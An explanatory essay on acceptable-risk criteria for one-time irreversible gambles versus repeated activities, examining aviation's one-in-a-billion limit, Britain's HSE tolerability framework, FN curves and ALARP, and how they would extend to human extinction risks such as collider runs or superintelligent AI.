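# Acceptable Risk for One-Time Irreversible Events and for Repeated Ones

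## What makes a gamble one-shot, and what is a risk criterion?

Rules about acceptable risk set how probable a harm may be before someone has to change or stop the activity that causes it. Regulators wrote most of them for things people do many times, such as flying airliners or running chemical plants, where an accident leaves survivors and records to learn from. With a few choices, however, the loss is permanent if they go wrong, and nobody gets another try. If an airline passenger accepts a tiny chance of death on every flight, perhaps for the sake of a holiday, why should humanity not accept an equally tiny chance of its own destruction, once, for a much larger gain?

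There is good data for the passenger's side of the comparison. IATA (2026), the global airline trade association, counted eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, and one for every 5.6 million flights over the five years to 2025. Some people survive fatal accidents, so IATA also calculates a "fatality risk" that weights each accident by the share of people on board who died. It averaged 0.12 per million flights, or about one chance in eight million for someone boarding a random flight.

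Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* compares two similar cases. People will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill even though a car might kill them. Under a theory that weighs outcomes by their probabilities, a project that raised world GDP by 0.1% would also be acceptable at some sufficiently small risk of human extinction. Anyone who objects to the project but would cross the road needs to explain the difference, which could lie in the size of the loss or in the structure of the gamble. Terms from risk regulation help to distinguish these two explanations.

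### Risk criteria

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes risk in the strict sense as the chance of a defined, unwanted event happening "in a specified period or as the result of a specified situation". A risk figure therefore always needs a denominator, such as a year, a flight or an experiment. Per-exposure risk is the probability of harm each time someone does the activity.

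A risk criterion is a rule for judging whether an estimated risk is acceptable. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces the International Organization for Standardization's standard vocabulary, defines risk criteria as "terms of reference against which the significance of risk is evaluated". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which an organisation sets its criteria while planning, then identifies and analyses the risks, and only then compares the results with the criteria. This order matters because someone who picks the limit after seeing the estimate can always pick one that the activity passes.

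The most familiar kind of criterion is a numerical ceiling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. It also lists criteria without a ceiling, under which a risk may be acceptable because the operator uses the best available technology, because the people who bear it have consented, or because it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. Regulators use other numbers only to decide when to look more closely at a risk. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), American agencies commonly treat a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a single death as unacceptable, but may act on a one-in-a-million chance.

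### One exposure and many

Suppose each exposure carries the same probability p of loss, independently of the others. The chance of coming through one exposure safely is 1 − p, and the chance of coming through n of them is (1 − p)^n. Cumulative risk, the probability of at least one loss over the series, is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the probability p of a loss on each exposure is one in a million, a thousand exposures carry a 0.09995% risk of at least one loss, almost exactly a thousand times the 0.0001% risk of a single exposure. A million exposures carry a risk of 63.2% rather than 100%, because some series of a million contain several losses and others contain none. Multiplying p by the number of exposures n gives a close estimate of the total risk while the product stays well below 1.

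The same per-exposure risk can therefore look negligible to one party and like a certainty to another. A traveller who takes a thousand flights at the average fatality risk has about one chance in 8,300 of dying on one of them. At one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, the airlines together have about one chance in a thousand of completing 38.7 million flights without a fatal accident. They should expect fatal accidents every year, and can judge their safety work by whether the rate falls.

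The formula depends heavily on independence. If physicists see a one-in-a-million chance that a law of nature makes a certain experiment always end in disaster, the first run shows whether that law holds. If that run is safe, a million more add no danger. The cumulative risk across all the runs is therefore one in a million, not the 63% that the formula gives for independent runs. Some gambles with very large stakes resemble this case more than a lottery with a fresh draw each time.

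### The risk to each person and the risk to all

Individual risk is the probability, usually per year, that a given person dies from a hazard. This probability depends on the person, so HSE points out that a national average of one in twenty million for deaths from hang-gliding would be meaningless. The relevant figure is the risk to people who hang-glide. Societal risk is the risk of many deaths in one event, and HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) treats it as a public concern in its own right. Stefánsson illustrates the difference with two Austrian cases. A train fire at Kaprun in 2000 killed 155 people, and the country held two days of national mourning. Road accidents killed 552 people in Austria during 2010, but few would call that a catastrophe.

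Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected loss of 8,000 deaths. Accidents killed an average of 198 people a year on board aircraft between 2021 and 2025, so the expected loss from that gamble equals about forty years of such deaths. One reply to the passenger analogy is therefore that the expected losses differ greatly even if the probabilities match.

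However, expected loss does not reflect how deaths cluster. If a million people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, the expected number of deaths is one, with a standard deviation of about one, and the chance that all of them die is effectively nil. If the risk instead comes from a single event that would kill them all, each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are unchanged, but the standard deviation is a thousand and the chance that everyone dies is one in a million. Stefánsson reports that the decision analyst Ralph Keeney defines the more catastrophic of two risks with equal expected deaths as the one with more deaths at a lower probability.

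Whether a society should mind the clustering is a further question. In another of Stefánsson's examples, Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village. Under the first option, a coin toss decides which one of them dies. Under the second, it decides whether both die or neither does. Either way, each doctor has a one-half chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is one. The village has good reason to prefer the first option, which always leaves it a doctor, while someone who cares most about equal outcomes might prefer the second.

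### Existential catastrophe

The extreme case of clustering is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the definition must cover more than extinction. "The extinction of the human species" is too broad, because the species must end some day and its replacement by equally intelligent and sentient descendants need not be a loss. "Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" avoids both problems but excludes a worldwide tyranny that never ends and a war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation.

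Including such cases means that permanence must also be estimated, since nobody living just after a totalitarian takeover could be certain that it would last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that, once it has happened, the loss is permanent. It uses a separate term for permanent losses that occur without the specified catastrophe. As an invented example, if the catastrophe has a 1% chance and one in ten such catastrophes would be beyond recovery, the product is 0.1%. Anyone who claims that a loss would be irreversible has to explain why the realistic routes to recovery would be closed.

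### Five features that "one-shot" runs together

A one-shot gamble is a choice whose bad outcome would be permanent and leave no second attempt. The phrase is also used more loosely to cover five features: a single trial, permanence, exposure of everyone at once, no learning afterwards and no earlier record. Gambles often have some of these features without the others.

Whether something counts as a single trial depends on whose trial it is and what it is grouped with. A surgical patient, for example, has a particular operation once and cannot set a bad result against later good ones. But surgeons may have done the same operation thousands of times. They know roughly how many patients die, they learn from the failures, and a hospital that treats a thousand patients can expect a death rate near the average. Stefánsson finds a similar ambiguity in outcomes. If a higher speed limit leads to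 155 extra road deaths, they may count as one result of one decision or as many separate results.

A loss is permanent if no recovery can follow it. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, represents permanence by including a survival term in the usual formula for social welfare. The term equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. In a depression or a war, consumption falls and later recovers while the term stays at 1. Extinction sets the term to 0, which removes all later welfare from the sum. A passenger's death is just as permanent for the passenger, but other people's lives go on.

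Insurance works because the many who escape a loss pay for the few who suffer it, but when a loss strikes everyone together, nobody is left to share the cost. The Australian Treasury lecture compares a technology with large benefits and a small chance of causing human extinction to a bridge that halves travel time but might collapse with everyone on it. Humanity can still recover from some very widespread losses, as it did after the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed perhaps 50 to 100 million people worldwide.

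People can learn from a disaster only if someone survives, evidence remains and someone collects it. Extinction makes this impossible, and even in aviation it is done imperfectly. IATA found that states completed only 63% of accident reports for 2019 to 2023 in line with their treaty obligations, and 19% in Africa. Learning from an event afterwards is different from having a record of earlier ones, which informs people before they choose. The maiden flight of a new aircraft design has no record of its own, though its engineers would learn a great deal from a crash.

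The table applies the five features to five cases. The entries for the last three refer to the feared outcomes: that the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, would ignite the atmosphere; that a particle collider would create something able to destroy the Earth; and that an AI far more capable than people would kill or permanently disempower them. The entries are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

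| Case | Single trial? | Permanent loss? | Everyone exposed at once? | No learning afterwards? | No earlier record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger flight | No | Only for those who die | No | No | No |
| Nuclear reactor | No, one of a fleet | Partly: deaths, contaminated land | No, a region | No | Partly: few large accidents |
| First atomic bomb test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Collider run | No, runs repeat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: cosmic rays cause similar collisions |
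| Creation of superintelligent AI | Disputed | Yes, if recovery is impossible | Yes | Yes, if recovery is impossible | Yes, apart from weaker systems |

A nuclear reactor is closer to a repeated gamble, like a flight, than its reputation suggests. HSE argues that the risk from one plant is too narrow a measure, because any plant in a programme could have a major accident, and that the relevant risk is that of the whole programme. A collider run is also one of a series, but a disaster in any run would end everything, including the series.

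AI is the hardest row to fill in. If the danger lies in one decisive system, creating it is a single trial, but if many developers build a succession of such systems, each may be a new exposure. The last column is easier to fill in. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), estimates of existential risk from AI rely on theoretical argument and expert judgement about events that have never occurred, and forecasters have no standard method for producing them.

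### A different rule, or the same rule with a stricter number

Someone who rejects the passenger analogy may be making either of two claims. The more modest one is that the ordinary rule still applies, but to a larger loss. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* applies the rule this way to collider experiments. It starts from established policy on radiation hazards, which accepts at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people, or an expected loss of 0.000005 deaths a year. Dividing that figure by eight billion people gives a maximum yearly probability of about 6 × 10^-16 for an event that kills everyone. The paper adds a margin for risk aversion and concludes that the acceptable probability must be far below 10^-15 per year, which is more than a billion times stricter than the limit for the radiation hazard. The argument requires no new principle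 and counts only people already alive.

A bolder claim is that such a gamble calls for a different rule. Stefánsson describes a society that manages mundane risks by maximising expected utility (the sum of each outcome's value weighted by its probability) but uses a more cautious rule for catastrophic ones. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) goes much further and would treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, on the grounds that people who keep accepting small "one-off" risks of ruin will eventually meet it. Under expected utility, a large enough gain can outweigh the risk, whereas a more cautious rule may forbid the gamble however large the gain.

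The five features matter for different reasons. Permanence and universal exposure make the loss bigger, and a calculation of expected loss can account for much of that. Having only one trial casts doubt on the calculation itself. One common defence of maximising expected utility, as Stefánsson notes, is that people who do it can expect to fare better in the long run, but a gamble that nobody will repeat has no long run of its own. The lack of an earlier record makes the probability hard to estimate, and a limit of 10^-15 is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether the true probability is 10^-20 or one in a hundred.

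## Where does aviation's one-in-a-billion limit come from?

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour looks like a good criterion to borrow because it is very strict, airliners rarely crash, and people arguing about advanced AI already cite it. Whether it suits a one-time gamble depends on how regulators arrived at the number and what it measures.

### From one in a million to one in a billion

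British regulators worked out the figure in connection with Concorde, the supersonic airliner they began assessing in the 1960s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later adopted it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives this history in an appendix. The document, circular AC 25.1309-1B, advises manufacturers on one way to comply with the rule for aircraft systems.

The British started from the accident rate at the time, about one severe accident per million hours of flight. They roughly estimated that a tenth of these accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems, or one per ten million hours. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European guidance text with the same derivation, explains that this rate became a ceiling because it seemed reasonable that new designs should do no worse.

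A ceiling on all these accidents together is awkward to use, because nobody can tell whether a design meets it until someone has analysed every system on the aircraft numerically. The British found that onerous. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

1 in 1 million × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million per flight hour, for all system failures together

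1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour, for each catastrophic failure condition

A failure condition is a dangerous or inconvenient state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all steering control, caused by one or more failures or errors. It counts as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

Nobody counted the hundred conditions, and the European text says the number was chosen "arbitrarily". If a design had a thousand such conditions, each exactly at the limit, together they would cause one accident per million hours, which is the rate the British had started with for accidents from all causes.

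The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the values since, reasoning that safety in service has been acceptable. The limit is therefore a past accident rate, reduced to the share due to aircraft systems and then divided by a convenient round number. No one weighed deaths against the benefits of flying or asked passengers what risk they would accept at any step.

### What the number counts

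The limit for catastrophic conditions is the bottom rung of a ladder on which worse effects must be rarer.

| Severity | Typical effect | Term in the rules | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million |
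| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion |

Section 25.4 of the American regulations, in the eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards* (2026), the government's online text, defines an extremely improbable failure condition as one "not anticipated to occur during the total operational life" of all aircraft of a given type. This definition has legal force but contains no number. The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the circular, which provides it as an aid to engineering judgement, without legal force.

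The circular expresses the limit as an "average probability per flight hour". An analyst calculates this probability by predicting how many times the failure condition will occur over the whole life of all aircraft of a type, then dividing by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

An aircraft type that flies 50 million hours would have five expected accidents from system failures at the pooled ceiling of one in ten million per hour. Any single failure condition at one in a billion has an expected count of 0.05, or about a 5% chance of ever happening, and can fairly be called "not anticipated". But with a hundred independent conditions at that level, the chance of at least one accident is over 99%, so the target allows for some losses. The FAA also accepts a calculated value up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion. If all hundred conditions were at that value,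 the expected total would rise to fifteen.

The risk on particular flights can be much higher than the fleet average. Suppose a backup pump is broken, without anyone knowing, on one flight in a thousand, and the main pump fails once in a million hours. The average chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour, which meets the limit, but passengers on the flights with the broken backup face a risk a thousand times higher. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the rules to address this. If a hidden failure and one more would together be catastrophic, manufacturers must now limit both the chance that the hidden failure is present and the remaining risk when it is. The FAA made the change partly because earlier standards had not controlled such failures well enough to prevent accidents and incidents.

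Measuring risk per flight hour can also mislead, because averaging over a long flight makes a risk confined to one phase look smaller. For such a risk, the FAA applies the limit per flight, dividing the risk by one hour however long the flight lasts. Suppose a fault matters only at touchdown and would cause a crash on five landings in a billion. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, the risk would be one in two billion per hour, and the design would pass. Under the FAA's rule, the risk is five in a billion per hour, and the design would normally fail.

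### Where regulators do without a number

The FAA restricts the figures to hazards that are "statistically controllable". It excludes pilot errors, for example, because it does not consider it feasible to assign them probabilities. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the previous version of the circular, took the same view of software, because nobody can assess how many errors remain in a program after testing. Software engineers follow prescribed development methods instead of estimating the probability of an error.

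Evacuation equipment is another exception. The FAA could not define scenarios for calculating a probability because too many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation, so it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. A separate rule for brakes says that a single failure may no more than double the stopping distance on the ground. Jammed flight controls are also exempt from the probability requirements. The FAA found it impractical to calculate probabilities for them and relies on a design rule instead.

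The FAA wants calculated probabilities to supplement engineering judgement, and a design that meets the one-in-a-billion limit is still unacceptable if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It also says that its numerical limits are not its goals or expectations for accident rates. The five accidents in the example are therefore what the original target would permit, not a forecast.

### No single failure may be catastrophic

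The most important restriction, that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, is older than the one-in-a-billion limit. An early version of the American rule, given in the FAA's *Equipment systems and installations* (2022), had no probabilities in its basic requirement, which was that manufacturers design systems "to prevent hazards to the airplane if they malfunction or fail". The original Concorde standard set no figure for individual catastrophic conditions either. It applied the restriction to every foreseeable single failure, however improbable.

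This principle, fail-safe design, remains in force. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight and show that the aircraft would survive, even if the manufacturer can prove that the part breaks only once in ten billion hours. The manufacturer must add a backup, keep systems apart so that one cannot damage another, warn the crew of failures, or limit the harm a failure can do. It usually needs a combination of these.

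Backups protect fully only if they fail independently. If each of two pumps has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing during an hour's flight, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in ten billion. But if one failure in a thousand comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a fire or a shared design error, the chance rises to about one in a hundred million, ten times the limit. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

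A narrow exception covers failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree would not happen. Engineers may not use probabilities to show that a failure qualifies. They also cannot rely on a clean record alone, because according to the FAA's 1988 circular, service experience without the failure may be extensive, "but it can never be enough".

When the FAA was drafting its 2024 rule on how system failures affect loads on the airframe, Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator asked it to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing supported including them. The FAA included them, saying that excluding them would reduce safety.

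### Which hours would count for an act done once?

The limit is no longer used only for conventional airliners. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe's regulator applies one in a billion to catastrophic failures in one category of vertical take-off aircraft. Although these aircraft are new, fleets of them will fly for many hours, so a rate per hour still makes sense.

The reasoning behind the limit hardly applies to an act done once. The "fleet" is a single act, so the predicted number of disasters is just the probability of disaster, and the number of hours to divide it by is a matter of choice. Suppose an experiment takes an hour and has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its rate is one in a million per hour, which is a thousand times the limit. If the experimenters stretch the same procedure over six weeks, the rate falls to about one in a billion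 per hour and meets the limit, even though the chance of destroying the world is still one in a million.

A long-running technology raises the opposite problem. A machine that runs for a century at a one-in-a-billion hourly risk of existential catastrophe has a total risk of about one in 1,100. With ten thousand such machines, each independent of the others, a catastrophe would be almost certain. As with a programme of nuclear reactors, whoever sets the limit has to decide whether it applies to each machine or to all of them together, and over what period, and these decisions can matter more than the hourly figure.

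The FAA's treatment of landings suggests that the risk of a brief, decisive act is better measured per act than per hour. The limit then becomes a plain probability. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes it this way, giving the permitted chance of losing an airliner as "one in one billion or less". But the original figure covers one failure condition for one hour, so a ten-hour flight with a hundred such conditions at the limit has a total risk of one in a million.

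Applying one in a billion to the whole risk of a one-time act is therefore much stricter than aviation's standard. Someone could instead apply it to each possible cause, but that requires a complete list of causes, which is hardest to compile for something new. Either choice might be defensible, but the Concorde derivation supports neither, because it started from an accident rate that people already tolerated, and a first attempt at something that could end humanity has no such rate.

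In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer, who teaches science and technology studies at the University of Bristol, accepts that critical systems on airliners now go more than a billion hours between failures, but doubts that calculation achieved this. To make a system ten times more reliable, engineers must anticipate events ten times rarer, and tests and models miss some of them. Manufacturers reached this reliability over decades by investigating failures and keeping the basic design stable. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer concludes that these practices transfer to other technologies much less readily than people believe.

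This is one scholar's interpretation, but it fits the FAA's defence of its numbers, which rests on how aircraft have performed in service. The agency also asks for extra caution with novel systems when there is too little data to check the analysis. Once service data comes in, manufacturers can relax some of that caution, for example by lengthening the intervals between checks. A one-time gamble can provide such data only after the risk has been taken. Demonstrating such a low probability in advance is a separate problem.

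The rule against single failures is easier to apply outside aviation. It doesn't require hours of operation, an accident record or an estimated probability. People can apply it before they act by asking whether one broken part, one person's mistake or one false assumption could cause a catastrophe by itself. For example, a laboratory holding a dangerous microbe could require two barriers with separate power supplies and staff.

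It does need a safe state to fall back on. An aircraft that loses an engine can land, but some irreversible acts leave no time to notice a failure and no safe state to return to. Independence is also hard to establish for something new. Two safeguards that depend on the same untested theory would count as one under the FAA's definition, and the plan would fail.

For some feared disasters, no backup is possible. If the first atomic bomb test had been able to ignite the atmosphere, no second system could have put the fire out. Under aviation's standards, the test could have gone ahead only through the exception for failures that simply would not happen. The physicists would have needed an argument that left no knowledgeable colleague in doubt, and a calculated chance of one in a billion would not have been enough.

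## What do tolerability limits and ALARP say about a risk to everyone at once?

The most severe category on the aviation scale is the loss of an aircraft, so the same limit applies to a failure that would kill two people and one that would kill five hundred. That is too coarse for a chemical plant or a nuclear reactor, where one accident could kill many people who never chose to be near it. Britain's HSE therefore has limits for the risk to each person and a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. For human extinction, the tolerable probabilities implied by these two kinds of limit differ by a factor of about 80 million.

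### Three regions and the limits between them

HSE developed the framework for nuclear power stations after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, and in 2001 extended it to the other hazards it regulates. The framework divides risks into three regions. An activity in the unacceptable region has to stop, whatever its benefits, unless its operator can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the tolerable region, people live with a risk for its benefits, provided the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. In the broadly acceptable region, HSE does not usually require the operator to reduce the risk further.

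In its earlier report on nuclear power, HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. People take an acceptable risk more or less as it is, but they keep a tolerable one under review and reduce it further when they can.

The boundaries are set by one person's yearly risk of death. A risk is normally unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear it "in the wider interest of society". Below 1 in a million it is broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE calls these figures guidelines, and the upper ones rarely matter in practice. Even in the group of industries that includes farming and forestry, about 1 worker in 13,000 died in 1999–2000.

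HSE built the framework from three kinds of criterion that regulators elsewhere sometimes use alone:

- An equity criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually as a ceiling on individual risk. By itself, it can push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases.
- A utility criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent. It has no ceiling, so it could permit a very high risk that was expensive to reduce.
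- A technology criterion demands state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE points out that furniture makers would then have to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

The ceiling on risk matters most in the unacceptable region, and the comparison of costs matters most in the other two. Standards of technology are secondary in all three.

HSE justifies the one-in-a-million boundary by comparing it with the risks people already run. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in any given year is about 1 in 100, so an extra 1 in a million is very small by comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission went further in 1986 and defined its safety goals by such a comparison. For people living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of accidental death from other causes. The same percentage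 applies to fatal cancers. At American death rates, the goals come to about 5 in 10 million a year for prompt deaths and 2 in a million a year for cancers. Neither figure depends on how many people a single accident would kill.

### The individual limit permits a great deal

If humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out this year, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in that way, which is exactly HSE's limit for the public. The limit is no stricter when eight billion other people are exposed, because it applies to each person's own chance of dying. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) lists among safety engineers' common mistakes the assumption that if ten people are at risk, the limit for each should be ten times stricter.

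Taken alone, the public limit caps extinction risk at 1 in 10,000 a year. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 820,000 expected deaths a year. At 1 in a million, where the risk becomes broadly acceptable, expected deaths would be 8,200 a year. The American goal for prompt deaths would allow a risk of 1 in 2 million a year, or 4,100 expected deaths.

Comparison with background risk also doesn't work here, because humanity as a whole plainly doesn't face the 1 in 100 chance of death each year that individuals do. If it did, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. An extra one-in-a-million risk that is trivial compared with a person's other risks may therefore be large compared with humanity's.

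A yearly limit also suits one person's lifetime better than humanity's. Someone who spends 80 years at the public limit has a total risk of about 0.8%, but humanity's total risk at the same limit would reach 63% over 10,000 years. For a one-time act, measuring risk per year is as arbitrary as measuring it per flight hour, as aviation does.

### FN curves and the fifty-death criterion

For accidents that could kill many people, risk analysts draw an FN curve, which plots the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Suppose a chemical site could have three kinds of accident: one that kills 10 people every 2,000 years on average, one that kills 100 every 20,000 years, and one that kills 1,000 every million years. The height of the curve at 50 deaths is the sum of the frequencies of the two larger accidents, about 1 in 20,000 a year.

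HSE's criterion is one point on such a plot. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year, so the site in the example passes. HSE based the criterion on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. Like aviation's limit, the criterion is based on a risk people had already put up with.

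HSE applies the criterion only to single major industrial activities, such as one company's chemical works or a pipeline. It warns that the figure may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, covered sites under Britain's major-accident regulations. It extended the single point into a line with a slope of −1 on an FN plot. Both axes of the plot are logarithmic, so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer. HSE described risks above the line as "uncomfortably high" but said that its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, so even at chemical sites the line had less force than the limits on individual risk.

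### Is one accident that kills 1,000 worse than 1,000 that kill one each?

The slope of the line determines how deaths in one large accident are weighed against the same number of separate deaths. At a slope of −1, frequency multiplied by deaths is always 0.01, or one expected death per century from accidents of a given size. A thousand deaths in one accident therefore count the same as a thousand separate deaths. A regulator who thinks the single accident is worse will draw a steeper line. Dutch regulators have used a slope of −2 for hazardous installations, which requires an accident with ten times the deaths to be a hundred times rarer.

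There are reasons to draw the line steeper. HSE argued in 2001 that a disaster can destroy public confidence in the regulator and the government, even if the precautions were very good. A town that loses a thousand people at once may also lose services that the survivors need, as a village does when it loses both its doctors. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of hazardous sites, says that inspectors will give more weight to the consequences where severe harm is possible, such as an explosion in a built-up area.

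The argument against this extra weight is that it can lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can pay for only one of two measures. The first removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, which saves one life on average. The second saves two people who would have died in separate accidents. If the regulator counts each death in a large accident as three, it will choose the first measure, and on average one more person will die than if it had chosen the second. In the withdrawn guidance, HSE noted that research had questioned explicit weightings like this, and it told assessors to rely on expected deaths.

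For industrial accidents, the objection seems the stronger argument, at least where the extra weight reflects embarrassment to institutions more than harm to survivors. But neither side's reasoning applies neatly to extinction. Nobody would be left to distrust the regulator or go without a doctor, so the usual reasons for a steeper line disappear at its far end. If extinction is worse than 8.2 billion separate deaths, it must be for some other reason, such as the loss of all later generations. Because that loss occurs only when the last people die, it would justify a sudden drop in the permitted frequency at the end of the line rather than a steeper slope along all of it.

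### Extending the line to 8.2 billion deaths

The following figures are an illustration and have no authority from HSE, whose criterion was never meant for anything like this. They start at 50 deaths and a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. Under a slope of −1, the limit for extinction is:

(1/5,000) × (50 ÷ 8.2 billion) ≈ 1.2 × 10^-12 a year

For a slope of −2, the ratio in the second bracket has to be squared.

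| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit, slope −1 | Yearly limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8.2 billion | About 1.2 in a trillion | About 7 in 10^21 |

The two lines agree at 50 deaths but differ by a factor of 164 million at extinction, so the limit for extinction depends mostly on the choice of slope. It also depends on the starting point. The collider calculation based on radiation policy used the same kind of division but started from a much smaller expected loss, so its limit was 6 × 10^-16, about 2,000 times stricter than the first line's.

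As in aviation, the total risk under a limit also depends on how many sites or activities it applies to. HSE's criterion covers one site at a time, so a thousand sites at the limit would together have an accident killing 50 or more people about every five years. A thousand separate activities, each with an extinction risk of 1.2 in a trillion, would have a total risk of 1.2 in a billion.

It would therefore be wrong to quote 1.2 in a trillion as Britain's limit on extinction risk. But we can compare the individual limit with HSE's limit for 50 deaths without extrapolating. The individual limit for the public would allow human extinction at 1 in 10,000 a year, which is half the frequency at which HSE considers 50 deaths at a chemical plant intolerable. Anyone who thinks extinction is more than twice as bad as 50 deaths has to conclude that meeting the individual limit is not enough.

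### What a safeguard would be worth

An operator whose risk is below the limits must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The test comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an operator may therefore have to adopt a measure that costs more than the harm it prevents.

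How far a measure's cost can exceed its benefit before it counts as grossly disproportionate depends on the risk. In its note for inspectors, HSE sets the multiple at no less than 1 or 2 for a risk that is nearly broadly acceptable, and at no less than 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable region. Suppose that a measure costs £3 million and would save one expected life, which HSE valued at about £1 million in 2001, so that its cost is three times its benefit. An operator near the unacceptable region would have to adopt the measure, while one with a much smaller risk might not.

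Now suppose, again as an illustration, that a safeguard would reduce a one-time extinction risk by 1 in a million. On average it would save 8,200 of the people now alive:

8.2 billion × 1/1,000,000 × £1 million = £8.2 billion

With a multiple of 10, the operator would have to spend up to £82 billion. If it were a nuclear operator, it could not argue that it could not afford this, because the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ignores ability to pay when it applies the test. A laboratory with a budget of £100 million would have to find the money or give up the experiment.

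Even so, £8.2 billion is probably too low. HSE took its £1 million from the appraisal of road schemes. It means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, or about £1 for a reduction of 1 in a million, and is not the price of a life. People who give that answer are thinking of an accident that would spare their children, their country and everyone else. They might well pay more than £1 to reduce the chance of losing these too, and the figure leaves out people not yet born, who cannot pay anything.

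### Pressure to relax the test

The principles behind HSE's framework have not changed since 2001. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and republishing the framework online, but it did not intend to change the principles.

Change is most likely in nuclear power. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a taskforce report on civil and defence nuclear regulation, found that ALARP sometimes led regulators and operators to pursue ever smaller risks at disproportionate cost. One example was the radiation dose that ONR treats as broadly acceptable for people outside a nuclear site. ONR derived it from the one-in-a-million boundary, and it is less than 1% of the dose an average person in Britain receives each year, mostly from natural and medical sources. The taskforce asked the government to define tolerable risk for nuclear power, and to direct regulators to treat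 any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to.

The government accepted the review's diagnosis in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). It appointed an expert panel to report by June 2026 and planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that clarifications on the definition of risk were more than 90 days late. Meanwhile, ONR (2026) proposed to raise its off-site figure fivefold, to a level that corresponds to a yearly risk of death of about 5 in a million on the usual assumption about radiation and cancer. Inspectors would not seek further improvements below that level.

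This may be sensible for small doses of radiation around a power station. But someone who applied the taskforce's rule to extinction would treat a yearly risk of 1 in a million as low enough by definition, and could reject a safeguard worth £8.2 billion even if it cost only a few thousand pounds.

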